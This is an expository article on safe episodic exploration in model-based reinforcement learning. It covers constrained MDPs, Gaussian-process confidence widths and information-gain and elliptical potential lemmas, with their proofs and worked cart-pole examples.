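# Information-gain lemmas and safe episodic exploration in model-based reinforcement learning

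## What does safe exploration in episodes require?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls some system, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors can damage systems such as robots or cars, so safe exploration means learning about the system while keeping every trial within a safety limit. A model-based agent uses its trials to fit a model of how the system behaves, and plans in that model before it acts on the real system. The number of trials it needs depends on the total uncertainty it can encounter along the way, and an information-gain lemma is a mathematical result that puts an upper limit on that total.

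### The decision problem

Picture a cart on a short track, with a pole hanging from it on a hinge. A motor pushes the cart left or right, and the task is to swing the pole up and balance it. Four numbers make up the state s: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The push is the action a. At each time step the system moves to a new state

s′ = f*(s, a) + w,

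where f* is a fixed function that the agent does not know, called the dynamics, and w is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. Most of the theory takes the noise to be Gaussian and independent from step to step.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. In each episode, the agent runs a policy for T steps, and then the system is reset to a starting state. Every step brings a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses this cart as a test case with the cost max{|p| − 0.5, 0}, where p is the cart's position. The cost is zero within half a unit of the middle, and beyond that it equals the distance past the half-unit limit.

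Add up reward and cost over an episode, average over the noise and the starting state, and the result is the two expected returns of a policy π on a system with dynamics f:

J_r(π, f) = E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ] and J_c(π, f) = E[ Σ c(s_t, a_t) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the goal is to find the policy with the largest J_r(π, f*) among those with J_c(π, f*) ≤ d, where d is the budget. The cart's budget is 0.75, which it would use up in three steps at 0.25 units past the mark.

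Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue for keeping the cost separate from the reward, partly because if the agent maximised reward minus cost, a large enough reward would outweigh any amount of damage.

Classical exploration methods favour rarely visited states and rely on being able to get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break long before such an agent had learned much. An agent that acts in one endless run must therefore also keep a way back to safety open at all times. In episodes, the reset provides that way back. It does not undo damage, which the cost is meant to capture, and somebody has to carry it out. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list manual resets among the practical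 limits of their method.

### Safe when, and in what sense

The CMDP as stated constrains only the policy that the agent ends up with. Many algorithms promise no more than that, and may break the constraint while they learn. Safe exploration demands that the policy π_n of episode n satisfy

J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d for every n,

including the first episode, when the agent knows least. Low reward during learning is tolerable; a broken budget is not.

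This requirement involves chance in two ways. The expectation in J_c averages over the noise in a policy's possible runs. The agent's model of f* may also be wrong, so the theorems' guarantees hold for all episodes together only with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses a small δ.

The requirement limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can still leave the permitted stretch. Suppose a policy keeps the cart within the marks nine times out of ten and incurs a cost of 7.5 the tenth time. Its expected cost is 0.75, so it counts as safe. A policy that sits 0.005 units past the mark for 100 steps in every run also counts as safe, because its cost is 0.5. But a policy that leaves the stretch in one run out of a hundred, at a cost of 100, has an expected cost of 1 and counts as unsafe. Limiting the expected cost is therefore different from limiting the probability of a violation,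 as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

A designer can still use a constraint on expected cost to limit the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that this probability is no larger than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. To keep the cart from leaving in more than 5% of runs, a designer can assign a cost of 1 to each step outside and set d = 0.05. However, this also rejects some policies that meet the 5% limit. A policy that leaves in only 2% of runs, but stays out for ten steps each time, has an expected cost of 0.2, which exceeds d.

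A stricter definition of safety requires the total cost to stay within budget with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this with the weaker and more common limit on expected cost. Another strict definition requires safety at each time step, and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for an agent that is still learning the dynamics. Setting d = 0 in the limit on expected cost would have the same effect, since a cost that is never negative and has zero expectation must be zero with probability 1. However, no policy can meet that limit under Gaussian noise, because the noise has a tiny probability of moving the cart any distance, which makes every policy's expected cost positive.

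When the budget is above zero, the expected-cost guarantee gives a weak bound on the cost of single runs. If the total cost is never negative and averages at most 0.75, then by Markov's inequality it reaches 7.5 in at most one run in ten. That may be enough for a cart in a laboratory, but probably not for a machine that works next to people.

### What the agent must know before it starts

In the first episode the agent has no data and must already stay within budget. For example, a simpler cart starts at p = 0.3, and its next position is a·p + b·u plus noise, where u is the push and a and b are unknown numbers. If a could be anything, the cart could land anywhere even with the motor off, because 0.3a could be arbitrarily large. No single choice of u prevents this for all values of a and b. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) states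 this impossibility for linear systems with two unknown parameters. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) states more generally that without a known safe set or some knowledge of the dynamics, no guarantee is possible for the first step or any later one.

In the linear case, knowing one safe controller may be enough. Apart from terms that vanish, the assumption in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* amounts to this. Work on episodic CMDPs similarly assumes a safe seed, which is one or more policies that the agent knows to be safe before it starts. As and colleagues assume such a set outright and suggest that it could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Vignola and colleagues start from a rough model with a known bound on its error, and require a policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every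 system the bound allows. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy that the agent can fall back on in the middle of a run. For the cart, the seed might be a policy that hardly uses the motor.

### Why chasing reward is not enough

The agent has to work outwards from the seed. Its safe set consists of the policies it can certify from its current data, and the best policy may lie outside that set at first. Swinging the pole up takes vigorous movement, which the agent can't certify from data about a cart that barely moves.

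An agent that always runs the most rewarding policy in its safe set can get stuck there. As and colleagues include a version of the cart task that gives a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is near the middle, and that penalizes large pushes. Among policies that never get the pole up, the best one leaves the motor off. An agent that only maximizes reward will therefore leave the motor off and collect the same uninformative data every episode. In their experiment, the purely greedy agent found only trivial policies.

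Optimism, the standard remedy in ordinary reinforcement learning, does not fully solve the problem. An optimistic agent tries a policy if some model that fits the data predicts a high reward for it. It has no reason to try other policies in the safe set once no such model predicts that they would beat the current best. But one of those policies, despite its low reward, might have produced the data needed to certify a much better policy outside the set as safe. So the agent must sometimes accept lower reward to collect data that could expand the safe set.

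There are two ways to count that payment. Simple regret is the shortfall of the final policy π̂ against the best policy π*, that is, J_r(π*, f*) − J_r(π̂, f*). Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of all the policies that the agent ran:

R(N) = Σ [ J_r(π*, f*) − J_r(π_n, f*) ], with n running from 1 to N.

Suppose the best return is 100. An agent that earns nothing for 50 episodes and 99 from then on has a simple regret of 1, but its cumulative regret is already 5,000 after those 50 episodes. Wendl and colleagues criticise guarantees on simple regret because they allow arbitrarily poor performance during exploration. A bound on cumulative regret is a stronger guarantee. If the cumulative regret R(N) grows more slowly than the number of episodes N, the average shortfall R(N)/N goes to zero, and at least one of the policies the agent ran has a shortfall no larger than that average.

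Sample complexity is the number of episodes, or of single measurements, that is enough to reach a stated accuracy, such as a simple regret of at most ε. In safe exploration, π* usually means the best policy that the agent can reach from its seed through policies it can certify as safe. A better policy may exist beyond a band of unsafe ones, but the agent may never be able to reach it, however much safe data it collects.

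### Predicting what the agent has not tried

To certify a policy before running it, the agent needs a prediction of f* at states and actions it has not visited, and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Gaussian-process regression gives both.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Each input z is a state together with an action, which makes five numbers for the cart. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two inputs are and gives the covariance between their outputs, so similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/ℓ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

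Now let the agent collect data. For one coordinate of the state, write y_n for the list of next values it has observed after n episodes, K_n for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and k_n(z) for the list of kernel values between a new input z and each measured one. The GP then predicts the value μ_n(z) with posterior standard deviation σ_n(z):

μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y_n

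σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_n(z)

Here I is the identity matrix. After n episodes of T steps, the agent has nT measurements, and it fits one such GP to each state coordinate. The formula for μ_n assumes a first guess of zero everywhere. Vignola and colleagues replace the zero with a prior model, so the GP has to learn only that model's error.

If k(z, z) = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, the second formula gives σ = 1 everywhere before any measurement. After one measurement, σ falls to about 0.10 at the measured input and to about 0.44 at an input with similarity 0.9, but stays above 0.99 at an input with similarity 0.1. σ represents epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, whereas the noise σ_w remains however many measurements the agent takes. The formula for σ_n depends on where the agent measures but not on the observed values y_n, so the total uncertainty can be bounded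 without knowing what the agent will observe.

A GP treats the unknown function as random, whereas the safety theorems treat f* as fixed and need a bound on how large and how rough it can be. They bound its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This space contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, with positive or negative weights, together with the limits of such sums. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that a function's norm is large if the function takes large values or is not smooth.

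If two inputs have similarity 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, while a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 4.47. Assuming that the norm of f* is at most B = 2 therefore rules out the second function.

Both the random and the fixed view use σ_n. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* shows that, without noise, σ_n(z) is exactly the largest error that the prediction can make at z for a function of norm 1. For a function of norm at most B, the error is then at most B·σ_n(z). With noise, the multiplier has to be larger and is usually written β_n. The confidence set consists of all functions that stay within β_n·σ_n of μ_n, which are the systems that the agent must still take into account.

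### From data to new policies

Early on, the expected cost of a policy that drives the cart at moderate speed might be 0.1 under some models in the confidence set and 1.4 under others. The agent has to plan for the worst model, and 1.4 exceeds the budget of 0.75. So the agent runs gentler policies that it can already certify and that pass through states where σ_n is still large. The new data lower σ_n there and shrink the confidence set, which narrows the range of predicted costs for the moderate policy, say to between 0.2 and 0.6. The policy is now within budget even under the worst model, so the agent may run it. Its episodes yield data about faster motion, which the agent needs to certify even faster policies.

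## How does data become a set of plausible models?

The plausible models are those in the confidence set. With one GP for each state coordinate j, a system f belongs to this set after n episodes if every coordinate satisfies

|f_j(z) − μ_{n,j}(z)| ≤ β_n·σ_{n,j}(z) for every input z.

For the cart, this gives four bands, around the predicted position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. If the coordinates share a kernel, the bands are equally wide. The set is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f* lies inside all the bands in every episode. As and colleagues prove their theorems for any β_n that makes the set calibrated, but they give no formula for β_n.

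The bands have to hold at all inputs at once, because the agent cannot know in advance which inputs it will need. It simulates each policy in the model, and every predicted state becomes part of the next input. If the bands held at any single input with probability 95%, they would fail at about one input in twenty. An agent that compares thousands of policies and keeps those with low predicted cost would tend to select policies that pass through those inputs, where the model underestimates the cost of dangerous states.

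The same applies to episodes. If the bands failed independently with probability 5% in each episode, the chance of them holding for 50 episodes would be only 8%.

### The width and its proof

The formula for β_n uses the maximum information gain γ_n, which measures how much n noisy observations can reveal about an unknown function. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + σ_w⁻²K) over all choices of n inputs, where K is the matrix of kernel values between those inputs. Depending on the kernel, γ_n grows like a power of ln n or like a power of n.

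Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly picks an input and observes a noisy value of a fixed function f with RKHS norm at most B. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f stays within β_n·σ_n(z) of μ_n(z) for all inputs z and all n, where

β_n = B + R√(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The constant R limits the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w satisfies this with R = σ_w, and so does zero-mean noise bounded between −R and R.

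The proof is easiest to follow with a general regulariser ρ, the number that the GP formulas add to the diagonal of K. (So far it has been σ_w².) Write φ(z) for the kernel centred at z, treated as a vector, so that f(z) = φ(z)ᵀf. Let V = ρI + Σ φ(z_i)φ(z_i)ᵀ collect the inputs so far and S = Σ w_i φ(z_i) the noise. Putting y_i = f(z_i) + w_i into the formula for μ_n gives

μ_n(z) − f(z) = φ(z)ᵀV⁻¹S − ρ·φ(z)ᵀV⁻¹f,

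and the posterior variance becomes σ_n²(z) = ρ·φ(z)ᵀV⁻¹φ(z).

The term with f is a bias that arises because the GP pulls its prediction towards zero where data are thin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this term is at most B·σ_n(z), and the noise term is at most σ_n(z)·‖V^(−1/2)S‖/√ρ. The remaining step is to bound ‖V^(−1/2)S‖, a self-normalised quantity that measures the accumulated noise relative to the accumulated data.

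The agent picks each input after seeing earlier noise, so the terms of S are not independent. But it still cannot predict the noise w_i when it picks z_i. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the noise according to some function g, so that the capital after n rounds is

exp( Σ [ g(z_i)w_i/R − g(z_i)²/2 ] ).

The condition on the noise tails ensures that this capital never grows on average. The same then holds for the average capital over all g drawn from a GP with kernel k/ρ, which works out as exp(‖V^(−1/2)S‖²/(2R²)) / √det(I + K/ρ). By Ville's inequality, a non-negative capital that starts at 1 and never grows on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times

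‖V^(−1/2)S‖ ≤ R√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/ρ)).

The log-determinant is at most 2γ_n, if γ_n is also computed with ρ in place of σ_w². Adding the two error terms gives

β_n = B + (R/√ρ)·√(2(γ_n + ln(1/δ))).

The bound on the noise does not involve z, so it covers all inputs, and Ville's inequality covers all times.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the noise bound in 2011 for functions with finitely many parameters. For infinite-dimensional function spaces, Chowdhury and Gopalan used a more complicated averaging argument, which introduced the extra 1 in their formula. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) show that the simpler argument also works for these spaces if it is applied to the first few basis functions and their number is allowed to grow. They also point out that Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis already contained essentially this result and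 that most work on kernels had overlooked it.

### From one function to a whole system

Vignola and colleagues use the following width for a system with d_x state coordinates:

β_n = B + √(2(γ_{nT} + 1 + ln(d_x/δ))).

The information gain now covers all nT observations. The d_x appears because the permitted failure probability δ is divided equally among the coordinates. For the cart's four coordinates, this adds only ln 4 ≈ 1.4 to the bracket.

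Vignola and colleagues present their lemma as the vector version of Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, but it omits the noise constant R. In the general formula, the square root is multiplied by R/√ρ, where ρ is the regulariser. Chowdhury and Gopalan set ρ to just above 1, whatever the noise, so R stays. Vignola and colleagues set ρ to the noise variance σ_w², and their noise is Gaussian with R = σ_w, so R/√ρ = 1. Omitting R is therefore correct as long as the regulariser equals the true noise variance. If a designer enters half the true standard deviation, the square root must be multiplied by 2. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) also proves a bound for regularisers that differ from the noise variance.

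### One width in numbers

The simpler cart's next position is a·p + b·u plus noise. With the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′, the function a·p + b·u has norm √(a² + b²). This example uses B = 2, σ_w = 0.1, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, and assumes that no input (p, u) is longer than 1. The information gain is largest when the agent splits its measurements equally between two perpendicular directions, which gives γ_{nT} = ln(1 + nT/(2σ_w²)). If the agent does this, the band at an input of length 1 changes as follows.

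| Episodes | γ_{nT} | β_n | σ_n | Half-width β_n·σ_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 0.0141 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 0.0045 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 7.9 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The multiplier rises slowly while σ_n falls quickly, so the band narrows.

The width of the band depends on the regulariser. After ten episodes, Chowdhury and Gopalan's version gives a half-width of 0.11, more than three times as wide as the other version's. Its multiplier is only about 2.5, but its regulariser of 1 makes σ_n ten times larger. Both bands are valid, but combining Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier with the other version's σ_n gives a half-width of 0.011, which neither theorem supports.

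Now suppose the agent leaves the motor off in every episode. Its data then contain no information about b, and σ_n stays at 1 for the input (0, 1), a full push from the middle of the track. The band's half-width there equals β_n, so it rises from 7.0 to 7.9 over 100 episodes. But the bound B = 2 limited the function to between −2 and 2 at this input before the first episode. If the agent used only the latest band, it would lose tighter limits it already had, and might have to revoke its certification of some policies.

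As and colleagues prevent this by keeping only the models that lie in the confidence sets of all episodes so far. This adds no risk, because calibration already means that f* lies in all of these sets at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The intersection cannot grow, so the worst-case cost of a policy never rises.

Vignola and colleagues plan with randomly sampled models and clip each one to the intersection after every episode. If f* is inside the intersection, clipping can only move a sample closer to f*. They need the repeated clipping only to prove that the final policy is near-optimal. Safety requires clipping the samples only once, to the band given by B.

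### If the function itself were random

The 2010 work by Srinivas and colleagues on Gaussian-process optimisation, which introduced the maximum information gain, also considered functions drawn at random from the GP. The width is easier to derive in this Bayesian setting. Given the data, f(z) is normally distributed with mean μ_n(z) and standard deviation σ_n(z), regardless of how the agent chose its inputs. For a finite list of D inputs, summing the failure probabilities over inputs and episodes gives a multiplier of √(2 ln(π²n²D/(6δ))). With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 5.9 in episode 10.

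The Bayesian multiplier contains neither B nor γ. In the linear example it is 5.9, only slightly smaller than β_n, which is 7.4. With a richer kernel and an information gain of 1,000, however, Vignola and colleagues' formula gives about 47, while the Bayesian multiplier stays at 5.9.

This guarantee is weaker because the failure probability now also averages over the possible systems. If a factory built many machines whose dynamics were independent draws from the GP, the bands would hold for at least 95% of them on average, but this does not give a 95% guarantee for one particular machine. Safety theorems for a fixed f* therefore use the RKHS width.

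Srinivas and colleagues derived a much larger multiplier for the fixed-function setting, which they called agnostic. Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it as √(2B² + 300γ ln³(n/δ)) for n measurements. It requires noise with a known absolute bound, which rules out Gaussian noise. Even ignoring that restriction, the multiplier after ten episodes of the linear example would be about 1,780 and the half-width would be 7.9, much wider than the band the agent started with. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula made the RKHS width usable. In their simulations of 30,000 rounds, an algorithm with the new width also accumulated much less regret than the original algorithm.

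### Must the width grow with the information gain?

Information gain appears in β_n, and it also bounds the sum of the variances σ_n² at the inputs an agent visits. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the half-widths at N successive measurements therefore add up to at most a constant times β_N√(Nγ_N). Since β_N grows like √γ_N, this bound grows like γ_N√N.

Vignola and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes contains the factor β⁴γ, which grows as γ³ because β has to grow with γ. If β did not have to grow with γ, the factor would grow only as γ, apart from logarithms.

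Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the √γ in β is necessary. If the inputs are fixed before any noise occurs, the multiplier at a single input is B + (R/√ρ)√(2 ln(2/δ)), with no √γ, or 4.7 in the linear example. Extending this to all inputs adds only a logarithmic term for typical kernels. They expected a similar width to hold for an agent that chooses its inputs as it goes.

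The existing confidence width cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor, because a matching lower bound holds for one kernel. In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) construct this kernel on a two-dimensional domain, along with a rule that picks each input based on earlier observations. With probability at least 6/11, the error at a point chosen in advance is at least a constant times (B + (R/√ρ)√γ_n)·σ_n. Hu and Simchi-Levi note that Lattimore's 2023 result, which Whitehouse and colleagues had thought settled the question, covers only a continuous-time version of the problem.

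The answer concerns the worst-case kernel and the worst-case rule for choosing inputs. It is still an open question whether √γ is necessary for the squared-exponential kernel or for the Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions.

An agent could also try to choose its inputs so that the narrower width applies. In Chowdhury and Gopalan's setting, it can do so by always measuring where σ_n is largest, since σ_n does not depend on the observed values. This does not work directly for an agent that learns dynamics, because the noisy observation s′ is also the state from which the agent takes its next step. Noise therefore influences the inputs even if the agent fixes all its actions in advance.

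Whitehouse and colleagues keep the √γ and change the regulariser ρ. A larger ρ gives each observation less weight in the GP, which lowers the information gain γ but increases the bias. They let ρ grow with the planned number of measurements at a rate that balances the two effects.

For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 and five inputs, as many as the cart has, the standard analysis bounds the cumulative regret after N measurements by roughly N. This bound is useless because regret never grows faster than N. With the larger regulariser, the bound falls to about N^0.83, and more complicated algorithms reach N^0.75. These results are for choosing single inputs. Vignola and colleagues keep ρ = σ_w² and instead assume a kernel for which γ_N³ grows more slowly than N.

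### Widths that an agent can compute

γ_n is a maximum over all possible inputs, and for most kernels only upper bounds on it are available, often with unknown constants. In an experiment with temperature sensors, even Chowdhury and Gopalan set γ to 1, a value they found by cross-validation.

The agent has a better option, because γ_n enters only in the last step of the proof. Before that step, the bound contains ln det(I + K/ρ), which the agent can compute from the inputs it has visited. If the simpler cart stays at p = 0.3 with its motor off for ten episodes, the multiplier is 5.9 instead of 7.4. An agent can use the resulting smaller width to run its policies, but a bound on the number of episodes still requires γ, because it has to hold before any data are collected.

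Other work tightens the inequality itself. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) computes the upper and lower limits at an input by convex optimisation instead of multiplying σ_n by a single number. This takes little computation when the problem is solved in its dual form. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a self-normalised bound that uses a running estimate of the noise variance instead of a fixed worst-case value. This should help when the noise is usually much smaller than its permitted maximum. However, the underlying inequality requires random terms with a fixed upper limit, which Gaussian noise lacks.

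Computing any of these widths requires fitting a GP, and the computing time for exact GP regression grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as many episodes take a thousand times as long. Approximate GPs are faster, but their errors can change the band so that it no longer contains f*.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn et al., 2026) derives, for one such approximation, a band that holds for all inputs and times. The approximation replaces the kernel with a finite number of sine and cosine waves whose frequencies lie on a regular grid, which turns GP regression into linear regression on those waves. The band's multiplier has the same B and log-determinant, the latter now computed from the waves, plus a term for the part of the function that the waves cannot represent at the measured inputs. The band also widens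 at each input z by the approximation error there.

For a kernel similar to the squared-exponential one, this error has an explicit bound, so the whole band is computable. In control experiments, the approximation explored about as well as a full GP and took less computing time on large data sets. But the method is limited to systems with few inputs, because the number of grid frequencies up to a given size grows exponentially with the input dimension m.

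## What does an information-gain lemma say, and how is it proved?

The maximum information gain γ_n, which already appears in the confidence width β_n, also limits the total uncertainty that an agent can encounter. The agent learns a lot about the function from a measurement at an input where σ is large. It can learn at most γ_N from N measurements, which limits how many of them can fall on such inputs.

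For the precise statement, let t count single measurements instead of episodes. Then σ_{t−1}(z_t) is the posterior standard deviation at the t-th input just before the agent measures there. Assume that k(z, z) ≤ σ_0² for every input z, so that no variance exceeds σ_0² at the start. Every sequence of inputs z_1, …, z_N then satisfies

Σ σ²_{t−1}(z_t) ≤ C·γ_N, where C = 2σ_0² / ln(1 + σ_0²/σ_w²).

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved this in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* while bounding the regret of an agent that searches for the maximum of an unknown function. The proof adds up the information from each measurement, then converts that information into variance.

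### What a single measurement reveals

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. The entropy of a normally distributed quantity with variance v is ½ ln(2πe·v). The information gain of a set of measurements is the entropy of the observations before the agent sees them, minus the entropy they would have if the agent knew the function.

Take one measurement at z_t. Before the agent makes it, the observation has variance σ²_{t−1}(z_t) + σ_w², because the agent is unsure of both the function value and the noise. If the agent knew the function, only the noise variance σ_w² would remain. The factor 2πe cancels in the difference, and the information gain is

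½ ln(1 + σ²_{t−1}(z_t)/σ_w²).

With σ_w² = 0.1, a measurement at an input with variance 1 yields 1.20 units of information, and one at an input with variance 0.01 yields only 0.048. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Some algorithms use this quantity directly as a reward for exploring. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Radji and Maillard, 2026) adds it to the ordinary reward and relates it to an older bonus of 1/√n for a state visited n times. For example, if the kernel treats all states as unrelated, the information from one more visit to a state after n visits is about 1/(2n), and its square root falls like 1/√n. The formula with σ also works in a continuous space, where counting visits is useless because an agent may never visit the same state twice.

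### From one measurement to N

The chain rule for entropy states that the entropy of N observations equals the entropy of the first N − 1 plus the entropy of the last one given the others. Applying it repeatedly splits the information gain I_N of the whole sequence into the contributions of its measurements:

I_N = ½ ln det(I + σ_w⁻²K_N) = ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²_{t−1}(z_t)/σ_w²).

I without a subscript is still the identity matrix.

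The entropy argument needs a function drawn at random from the GP, but the formula also holds for a fixed f*, because it is an identity about determinants. Adding the input z_N to the matrix K_{N−1} + σ_w²I gives it one more row and column, which multiplies its determinant by

σ_w² + k(z_N, z_N) − k_{N−1}(z_N)ᵀ (K_{N−1} + σ_w²I)⁻¹ k_{N−1}(z_N).

The terms after σ_w² equal the posterior variance, so the factor is σ_w² + σ²_{N−1}(z_N). Dividing by σ_w² at each step and taking logarithms gives the sum above.

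The identity therefore holds for every list of inputs, however the agent chose them and whatever f* is, even if the kernel is a bad match for f*. With a bad match, σ still shrinks, but the prediction can be far off at inputs where σ is small. The lemma concerns only σ, and the confidence width relates σ to the actual errors.

The remaining step turns information back into variance. Write u = σ²_{t−1}(z_t)/σ_w² for the variance relative to the noise. New data never raise a variance, so u lies between 0 and U = σ_0²/σ_w². The function ln(1 + u) is concave, which means that its graph lies above the straight line from its value at 0 to its value at U. Hence

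u ≤ [U / ln(1 + U)]·ln(1 + u).

Multiplying by σ_w² and summing over all measurements gives Σ σ²_{t−1}(z_t) ≤ C·I_N. Since γ_N is the largest possible value of I_N, the lemma follows.

The inequality ln(1 + u) ≤ u also gives a lower bound of 2σ_w²·I_N on the sum of the variances. Total variance and information therefore differ by at most a constant factor when σ_0² and σ_w² are fixed.

Confidence bands involve standard deviations instead of variances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of N numbers is at most √N times the square root of the sum of their squares, so

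Σ σ_{t−1}(z_t) ≤ √(C·N·γ_N).

Dividing by N shows that the average standard deviation is at most √(C·γ_N/N). If γ_N grows more slowly than N, this average goes to zero.

For a system with d_x state coordinates, Vignola and colleagues measure uncertainty by the length of the vector of all d_x standard deviations. If the coordinates share a kernel, the squares of these lengths add up to at most d_x·C·γ_N. The cart has four coordinates, so its bound is four times the bound for one coordinate.

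### One input measured 100 times

Suppose σ_0² = 1 and σ_w² = 0.1, and the agent measures the same input 100 times. After t − 1 measurements the variance there is 1/(1 + 10(t − 1)), so it starts at 1 and drops to 0.091 and then 0.048. The 100 variances, one before each measurement, sum to about 1.50.

Every entry of the matrix K_N is one, so its only non-zero eigenvalue is 100. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, gives the resulting information as ½ ln(1 + N/σ_w²), which here is ½ ln 1001 ≈ 3.45. Multiplying this by the constant C = 2/ln 11 ≈ 0.834 gives the lemma's bound on the sum of variances, about 2.88.

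At the other extreme, the agent could measure 100 inputs so far apart that their similarity is practically zero. Measuring one input then doesn't help predict the others, so the variance is 1 every time.

| | Same input 100 times | 100 unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information I_N | 3.45 | 119.9 |
| Sum of variances | 1.50 | 100 |
| Bound C·I_N | 2.88 | 100 |
| Sum of standard deviations | 6.8 | 100 |
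| Bound √(C·N·I_N) | 17.0 | 100 |

For unrelated inputs the bound is exact, because every variance equals σ_0², where the straight line in the proof meets the curve. For the repeated input, only the first variance equals σ_0². The other 99 variances add up to 0.50, but they contribute 1.88 to the bound.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step loosens the bound on the sum of the standard deviations by a further factor, because it is exact only if they are all equal. Here they range from 1 down to 0.03, and the lemma overstates their sum by a factor of 2.5. That is modest for a bound that must hold for every possible sequence.

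The constant C makes the bound looser when the agent starts out very uncertain. Raising σ_0² from 1 to 100 increases C from 0.834 to about 29. For the repeated input, each tenfold increase in the number of measurements then adds 33 to the bound but only about 0.23 to the actual sum. One measurement removes nearly all of the large initial variance, but the lemma uses the C computed from that variance for every measurement.

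### The elliptical potential lemma

With the linear kernel, the unknown function is a weighted sum of the m input coordinates, and the lemma becomes a standard tool for linear problems. The matrix V from the proof of the confidence width is then

V_t = σ_w²I + Σ z_s z_sᵀ, with s running from 1 to t.

As in that proof, the posterior variance is σ_w²·zᵀV_t⁻¹z. The identity for the information gain becomes

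det V_N / det V_0 = Π (1 + z_tᵀV_{t−1}⁻¹z_t).

The weight vectors that fit the data to a given degree form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. Its volume is proportional to 1/√det V_t, and zᵀV_t⁻¹z measures how far it extends in the direction z. A measurement in a direction where the ellipsoid is long greatly reduces its volume. I_N is the total decrease in the logarithm of the volume.

This explains the name elliptical potential lemma. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* traces it to a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, to Srinivas and colleagues, and to 2011 work by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári on linear problems.

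The determinant is easy to bound. If no input is longer than 1, the eigenvalues of V_N add up to at most mσ_w² + N, and for a given sum their product is largest when they are all equal. This gives

γ_N ≤ (m/2)·ln(1 + N/(mσ_w²)).

For the simpler cart, with m = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, ten episodes of 100 steps give the value of 10.8 used earlier for the confidence width. With σ_0² = 1, the constant C is 0.433, so the variances at all 1,000 inputs sum to at most 4.7. After 100 episodes and 10,000 measurements, this limit rises only to 5.7.

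In *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020) prove the same kind of bound differently, by tracking the eigenvalues of V_t directly. Each measurement raises some eigenvalues and lowers none. The paper shows that zᵀV⁻¹z, with V taken just after the measurement, is at most the sum of the increases, each divided by the new eigenvalue. An increase from λ to λ′ contributes (λ′ − λ)/λ′, which is less than ln(λ′/λ). When these logarithms are summed over time, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the logarithm of the ratio of each eigenvalue's last value to its first.

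Their argument also covers powers of V⁻¹ other than the first. It uses the value of V after each measurement, whereas the agent's uncertainty before a measurement depends on the value of V at that point. If σ_w² ≥ 1 and no input has norm greater than 1, switching between the two values changes the sum of standard deviations by at most a factor of √2.

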